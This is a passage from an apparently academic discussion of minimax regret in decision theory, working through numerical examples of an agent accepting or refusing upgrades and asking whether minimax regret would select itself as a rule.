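2. For any rule, the average of its expected utilities at those two values equals its expected utility at p = 0.08. No rule does better there than the midpoint rule.
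3. A rival with less regret at one end of the range must therefore have more at the other, so no rule has a largest regret below 0.245.

A different mix of offers reverses the verdict. Suppose the vendor will offer one of two upgrades, each with probability 1/2, and both have the payoffs of the standard case and the same p. Minimax regret makes the agent accept either one, with a largest regret of 5. If the agent instead accepted one upgrade and refused the other, its expected regret would be 4.5 at p = 0.01 and 2.5 at p = 0.15, so the largest would be 4.5. By the minimax regret standard, the agent should therefore adopt this second policy, even though it treats two equally good upgrades differently.

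Randomizing solves that problem. If the agent accepts either upgrade with probability 9/14, its largest regret is about 3.2, the lowest possible. In the uniform series, however, randomizing this way raises the agent's largest regret per offer from 0.245 to about 0.33. Not knowing which offer will come already provides a hedge, so the extra randomness only adds mistakes.

Whether minimax regret chooses itself varies in Pettigrew's own setup too. With a credal interval from 0 to 1, the version without randomizing does choose itself, because its regret is 0.05 in both states and no rule can lower one without raising the other. With an interval from 0 to 0.4, it acts on a probability of 0.2 and has a largest regret of about 0.0067. A maximizer using a probability of 0.22 would have a largest regret of about 0.0059, so minimax regret does not choose itself.

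It is still an open question whether an agent that uses minimax regret would, in general, choose minimax regret as its rule. The answer depends on the problems the agent expects and on whether it is allowed to randomize. These calculations do not cover Halpern and Leung's version, in which the imaginary rival knows whether the upgrade will fail.
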